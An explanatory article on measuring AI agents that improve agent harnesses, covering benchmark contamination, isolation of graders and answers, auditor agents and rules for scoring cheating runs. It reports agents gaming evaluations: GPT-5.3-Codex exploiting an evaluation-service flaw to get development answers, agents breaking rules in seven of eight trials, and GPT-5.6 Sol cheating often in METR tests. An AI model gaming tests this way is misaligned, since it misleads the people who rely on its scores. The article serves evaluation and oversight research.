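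If benchmark developers publish the result of every item, as has been proposed, outsiders can use the results to check the benchmark, but the next improver can also use them to see where to concentrate. Developers could delay publishing the results until they retire the test set.

Reuse can also happen across companies. If ten teams test their harnesses on the same tasks and only the highest scorer publishes its code, the published harness carries some information about the test, and the next improver may borrow that harness.

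### Comparing original and rewritten tasks

A rewritten task calls for the same skill as the original but has a different answer. For the log-summary task, the tester could change the dates, the filename and the contents of the logs. An agent that has learned to calculate date ranges will still succeed, while one that relies on the stored hint will not.

Suppose a search produces these success rates in per cent on 100 original tasks and 100 rewritten ones.

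| | Seed harness | New harness | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 50 | 65 | 15 |
| Rewritten tasks | 50 | 53 | 3 |

If the two sets are equally hard, three points of the new harness's improvement are general and 12 are specific to the original tasks.

The equal seed scores suggest that the sets are equally hard, but the scores could also match if the rewritten tasks are easier and the model has memorized answers to some of the originals. Testing a model trained before the originals appeared could check this, since it can't have memorized them. Difficulty matters because it limits how much a harness can raise the score. If careless rewriting made half the tasks impossible, a harness with a general improvement of 15 points would gain only 7.5 on the rewritten set, and the tester would wrongly call the other 7.5 points task-specific.

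The estimate of 12 points is also noisy, because it combines four scores. With one attempt per task and harness, its standard error can be as large as ten points, so the true value could easily be zero. Five attempts per task reduce the standard error to about 4.5 points and give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 21. All the attempts on the original tasks should be new, because if the tester reuses the score that led to choosing this harness, lucky results will look like task-specific knowledge.

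The 12 points might come from stored hints, the improver's memory of the benchmark, or ordinary overfitting, and even a precise estimate doesn't show which. Removing suspicious lines and running both sets again would help to separate these, as would changing one detail at a time. If the tester renames `summary.csv`, the hint never appears and the agent loses its advantage. If the tester changes only the dates, the hint still appears but is wrong, so the new harness may do worse than the seed.

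Testing a harness with another model is not a substitute for testing it on new tasks. The harness from *Agentic Harness Engineering* raised the scores of models from three other families by 5.1 to 10.1 points, which the paper interprets as a sign of general engineering knowledge. But these models attempted the same 89 Terminal-Bench tasks used in the search, so a hint stored in the harness would help them too. A different benchmark is a stricter check. On SWE-bench Verified, the harness scored 75.6%, compared with 75.2% for the seed, and used 12% fewer tokens, so something useful carried over. The small gain in success doesn't prove that the seven-point gain on Terminal-Bench was specific to that benchmark, because SWE-bench Verified tests a different kind of work, fixing bugs, and its faulty tests limit how high any harness can score.

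Rewritten tasks have the opposite weakness. They keep the benchmark's format, time limits and grading style, so they won't expose a harness tuned to those features. Evaluators need both kinds of test to distinguish knowledge of particular tasks from knowledge of the benchmark.

### What the remedies cost

Private tasks offer the broadest protection against contamination, because neither training data nor a published harness can contain much about tasks that outsiders haven't seen. OpenAI cites GDPval as an example, where professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results, and calls this approach resource-intensive but increasingly necessary. But secrecy makes faulty tests harder to find. OpenAI judged about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks broken even though outsiders could inspect them, so a private benchmark needs independent auditors with access to its tasks.

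For benchmarks that have to be public, OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings. A canary string is a unique piece of text in the benchmark's files that lets AI companies filter those files out of their training data. Both measures take almost no effort, but a canary string works only if companies look for it, and anyone who discusses a task in a blog post will probably leave the string out.

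If tasks are newer than both the improver's model and the task agent's model, neither model can have seen those exact tasks in training, even if the tasks are public. This protection ends when the next model comes out, so designers have to keep writing new tasks, and a change in scores from one year to the next may only mean that the new tasks are easier or harder. The shadow evaluations with unpublished research papers used tasks that were both new and private, but covered only two questions.

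Rewriting a task takes less work than creating a new one, since a language model can draft it from the original. Most of the work is checking that the new task is fair and about as hard as the old one. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 flagged tasks, for a total of at least 1,430 reviews. Once a rewritten set is public, it can enter training data like any other.

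Limiting access to the test set is the cheapest safeguard, but it slows development the most. An improver that receives only a single final score can't learn why its harness failed, so it also needs a good search set. Limiting access also doesn't help if the model saw the tasks in training.

A tester with a modest budget could use public tasks for the search and keep private tasks for the final test. Contamination of the search set wastes effort and may mislead the improver, but it can't directly inflate a score on the private tasks. The private set still has to be large enough to measure the improvement.

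## Keeping the answers and the grader out of the agent's reach

Private test tasks only help if the agent can't access them, which is harder to ensure when its job is to edit the software that runs agents. An agent that repairs a calendar has no reason to open the code that starts runs, counts tokens or records results, but an agent that edits agent software often has to work on such code, and the benchmark may use some of it to measure results.

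Suppose Magpie's runs keep ending after 30 minutes. If its makers put that limit in the harness to save money, Magpie is allowed to raise it. If the tester imposed the limit to give the old and new harnesses equal time, raising it ruins the comparison. The edit could be the same line in both cases, so before the search starts, the tester has to specify what Magpie is allowed to change.

One way to do so is to write the score as

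$$J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(o_i, y_i),$$

where $o_i$ is what the task agent produces on task $i$, $y_i$ is the reference answer or hidden test, and $g$ is the grader. The output $o_i$ depends on the model $f$, the harness $H$ and the budget. The improver may change $H$ and so change $o_i$. It may not change the grader, the model or the budget, and it may not put the answers $y_i$ into $H$. Written instructions alone don't enforce this, which is why VeRO has permission control.

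### The Meta-Agent Challenge

In the Meta-Agent Challenge, which Lu and colleagues published in June 2026, a coding agent writes a program that uses a language model to answer questions or carry out tasks. The program must use Qwen3-8B, a small model, for mathematics, science and competitive programming, and Claude Haiku 4.5 for the other two domains. The coding agent can submit drafts to an evaluation service, which marks each development task right or wrong and returns the overall accuracy.

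The table gives average scores over three runs in per cent.

| Domain | Development tasks | Test tasks | Hours | Human-built baseline | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME) | 60 | 60 | 12 | 73.3 | 78.3 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| Science | 591 from HLE | 198 from GPQA Diamond | 12 | 59.7 | 57.2 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 732 | 323 | 12 | 55.5 | 55.7 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
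| Bug fixing (SWE-bench Verified) | 250 | 250 | 24 | 63.7 | 60.9 (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Command line | Terminal-Bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 24 | 32.6 | 39.3 (Claude Opus 4.7) |

The agent works in one container, and the answers to the development and test tasks are in another. A high score should therefore come from a program that solves the tasks, not one that copies the answers.

As a further safeguard, the evaluation service requires a secret key to run the test tasks, and the key enters the agent's container only after development has ended. Without this restriction, the agent could use the test set as a selection set, even if it never saw an answer.

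The service also routes every call to the task model through a proxy that enforces the quota and logs each one. This keeps the model and the budget fixed, so a tester can't mistake the effect of a stronger model or extra calls for better program design. A scan of the agent's code checks for connections that would bypass the proxy.

After each run, an auditing agent reads the submitted program, the logs and the scores. It looks for violations that the other protections might let through, such as stored answers or repeated guessing. It then returns a verdict of clean, suspicious or cheating, along with its evidence.

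These protections don't cover answers available elsewhere. All the tasks come from public benchmarks, and programs in the science domain may search the web. The submitted program also runs in the container that holds the answers, which weakens the separation.

In *AgentDiscover* (2026), agents search for better solutions to set problems. The system applies the same principle to an improver-like agent that revises the other agents' guidance between rounds. This agent can read their transcripts but not change them, and it has no access to the evaluator or the solutions' code. The evaluator scores a copy of each solution in a separate container, which in most set-ups has no network connection. The guidance can therefore draw on what went wrong in earlier attempts, but not on the hidden data.

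### How often the agents matched people

Lu and colleagues tested 39 configurations, each pairing one coding agent with one domain. Five beat the human-built baseline on average: Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in mathematics, Opus 4.6 in programming, and Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on the command line. Three of the five leads were less than two points, well within the variation between runs.

The number of successes depends on the baseline. In bug fixing and command-line work, Lu and colleagues ran two established harnesses, Terminus-2 and OpenHands, and counted an agent as successful only if it beat Terminus-2, the better of the two. Seven of the 39 configurations would have succeeded against OpenHands. In the other three domains, the baseline seems to be a minimal program with a standard prompt, which Lu and colleagues describe as a lower bound. Eighteen of the 21 configurations failed to beat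 it. This result is worse than "rarely matched human engineers" suggests, because no engineer had spent much time on those baselines.

The successful mathematics programs were also simple. The best programs for question answering asked the model several times and took a majority vote. The five-point lead in mathematics may therefore come largely from extra attempts, which the quota allowed but the minimal baseline probably didn't use.

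Results from the same agent varied widely. In 13 of the 39 configurations, the standard deviation over three runs was above 10 points, while for the human-built programs it was at most 5.3. Six of the 13 were in bug fixing, where Opus 4.6's programs scored 60.0%, 51.2% and 21.6%. In science, Sonnet 4.6's programs scored 56.5%, 58.5% and 0%. Several zeros in the challenge came from programs that didn't save their answers as they went and lost everything when time ran out.

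The human-built programs stayed the same in all three runs, while the agents wrote a new one each time, so most of the agents' variation came from the programs they wrote, not from noise in the scoring. The comparison doesn't show that people are more consistent designers, because testing that would require several engineers to each write a program from scratch under the same time limit.

### Five flagged runs and eight test cases

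The auditor flagged five of the 117 runs for rule violations. Lu and colleagues report that the protections blocked every attempt and that no violation raised a run's test score. Three of the five runs were by GPT-5.3-Codex, and each scored lower than that agent's other two runs in the same domain. An agent may be more likely to break the rules when its legitimate work is going badly, but three runs are too few to establish that.

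The protections had worked less well while Lu and colleagues were still building the benchmark. GPT-5.3-Codex exploited a flaw in the evaluation service and obtained the answers to all 591 development questions in science. It didn't get the answers to the separate test set, so the test scores were still usable. But such a leak makes the development scores useless, and the agent loses the feedback it needs to improve its program.

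To check the auditor, Lu and colleagues needed runs with known violations. Coding agents almost always refused when asked directly to attack the benchmark, so the researchers gave an agent the usual assignment without working access to the model its program needed. The agent broke the rules in seven of eight such trials and still produced a valid program in the other. The auditor agreed with a human reviewer on all eight.

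Eight correct verdicts provide very little evidence about the auditor's error rate. If it misses a fraction $m$ of violations, it catches seven out of seven with probability $(1-m)^7$. This probability is still 5% when $m = 0.35$, so the auditor could miss a third of all violations and still get this result. It would have to catch 59 violations out of 59 for us to conclude with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 5%. The trials provide even less evidence about false alarms, because only one run was clean. A false-alarm rate of about 4% would be enough to produce five flags in 117 runs.

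The trials were also unusually easy to judge, because an agent with almost no legitimate way to succeed will probably break the rules more openly than one that takes a single shortcut during 12 hours of real work. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, shows how much the choice of cases matters. Its two judge models agreed on 93.6% of runs. On 25 cases with clear human labels, mostly chosen because they were difficult, each judge matched the label only 19 times. The judges agreed on 23 of these cases but were wrong on five of them, so agreement between models is not a good substitute for human labels.

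Judges do better when the task is small and the rules are clear. In *EvilGenie* (2025), which uses programming-contest problems, GPT-5 as the judge had one false positive on the unambiguous problems and caught every violation the researchers knew of. They expect judging to be harder in larger codebases, and a harness is usually a larger codebase with less obvious rules.

An auditor also needs the right records. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) had people label 456 runs from three agent benchmarks, selected from more than 31,000 public runs. With records from the computers that ran the tests, their system was 96% accurate at telling whether an agent had used a weakness in a task or had only been exposed to it. A detector that read only the agent's transcript was 36% accurate. The transcript doesn't record everything that happens outside the conversation, such as which files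 the grader finally read. The auditor in the Meta-Agent Challenge has more than a transcript to work from, so it is probably more than 36% accurate, but nobody has measured its accuracy on ordinary runs.

Zheng and colleagues also found that a separate grader removes most of the exposure in four of their seven categories, which is a strong reason to use one. It doesn't help if the system awards credit when the grader fails, or if the grader accepts work that doesn't meet the purpose of the task. In one task with a separate grader, one agent copied leaked answers and another solved the task honestly, and both got full marks. A tester who found the weakness would be wrong to treat both runs as violations.

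The Meta-Agent Challenge would benefit from a human review of some runs that its auditor passed. If people checked 60 of these runs at random and found no violations, the share of passed runs with violations would probably be below 5%. The auditor, Claude Opus 4.6, was also one of the contestants, so a second auditor from another company would be a sensible check. Scale Labs tested the protections in RSI Bench directly by having agents try to break the graders before it accepted a task.

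### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Even with a perfect auditor, the tester has to decide how to score a run that broke the rules. METR (2026) found in June that this decision mattered more than anything else in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of human expert work, that the model is expected to complete half the time. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness.

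| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon, hours | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | over 270 | not given |

METR normally counts such runs as failures, which puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, so GPT-5.6 Sol is behind it under the usual rule and far ahead under the other two rules. METR considers none of the three values robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

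Human reviewers can't remove this uncertainty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a more thorough audit than the one in the Meta-Agent Challenge. METR uses language models, keyword searches and staff to flag suspicious runs, and several people check each flagged run before METR changes its score. The reviewers can establish that a model cheated on a task, but not whether it would have solved the task without cheating.

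The shortage of long tasks makes the problem worse. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. When METR discarded the cheating runs, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). More long tasks should make the estimate less dependent on a handful of runs, but METR will still need a rule for counting violations.

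### Failures, discarded runs and separate rates

Lu and colleagues included the flagged runs in their averages at their original scores because they judged that the violations hadn't raised those scores. In bug fixing, the alternatives would have changed the order of two agents, each of which had one flagged run out of three. The table gives their average scores in per cent.

| Treatment of the flagged run | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
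|---|---|---|
| Keep its score | 29.3 | 39.3 |
| Count it as zero | 27.3 | 23.7 |
| Discard it | 41.0 | 35.6 |

Gemini leads by ten points in the published averages but trails under the other two rules. The runs vary so much that none of these gaps is good evidence that one agent is better.

The choice of how to score rule violations can change the sign of a lift. Suppose the seed harness solves 50 of 100 tasks without breaking any rules. With the new harness, the agent solves 48 within the rules, breaks the rules on ten and fails the other 42. The lift is eight points if violations count as successes and minus two if they count as failures. If the tester discards those ten runs, the new harness scores 48 of 90, or 53.3%, for a lift of 3.3 points. METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so an improver that edits prompts could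 accidentally raise the violation rate.

Counting violations as failures makes sense for a company choosing a harness, because the company can't use work that an agent obtained by breaking the rules. This scoring also removes the reward for cheating. But the score may understate the agent's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly.

Discarding the runs in which the agent cheated avoids counting them as successes or failures, but this favours an agent that cheats mainly on hard tasks, because the remaining tasks are easier. Dropping the same tasks from the seed harness's results makes the comparison fairer, but the lift then excludes the tasks where the agent cheated. If the tester can fix the weakness that allowed the cheating, rerunning both harnesses on those tasks is better than any rule for counting the old runs.

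A separate violation rate keeps information that a single score loses. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built CheatBench to measure this rate. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports a cheating probability of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3 and 78% for Grok. Those rates depend on the tasks and prompts, so they can't be used to predict how often the same models would cheat while editing a harness. A harness benchmark has to measure its own violation rate for both the seed harness and the new one.

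A reasonable report for the invented harness would give a lift of minus two points with violations counted as failures, a rise in the violation rate from 0% to 10%, and the eight-point lift as an upper limit. The tester should choose the main scoring rule before seeing any scores, because afterwards it would be easy to pick the rule that favours the harness they prefer.

These rules apply to violations by the task agent, which affect one attempt at a time. If the improver obtains test answers during the search, they may influence every later version of the harness, and rescoring individual runs can't correct for that. The tester then has to discard the harness, close the leak and repeat the search from the seed. The final test also needs new tasks if the improver's stored notes or its model might still contain the old answers.
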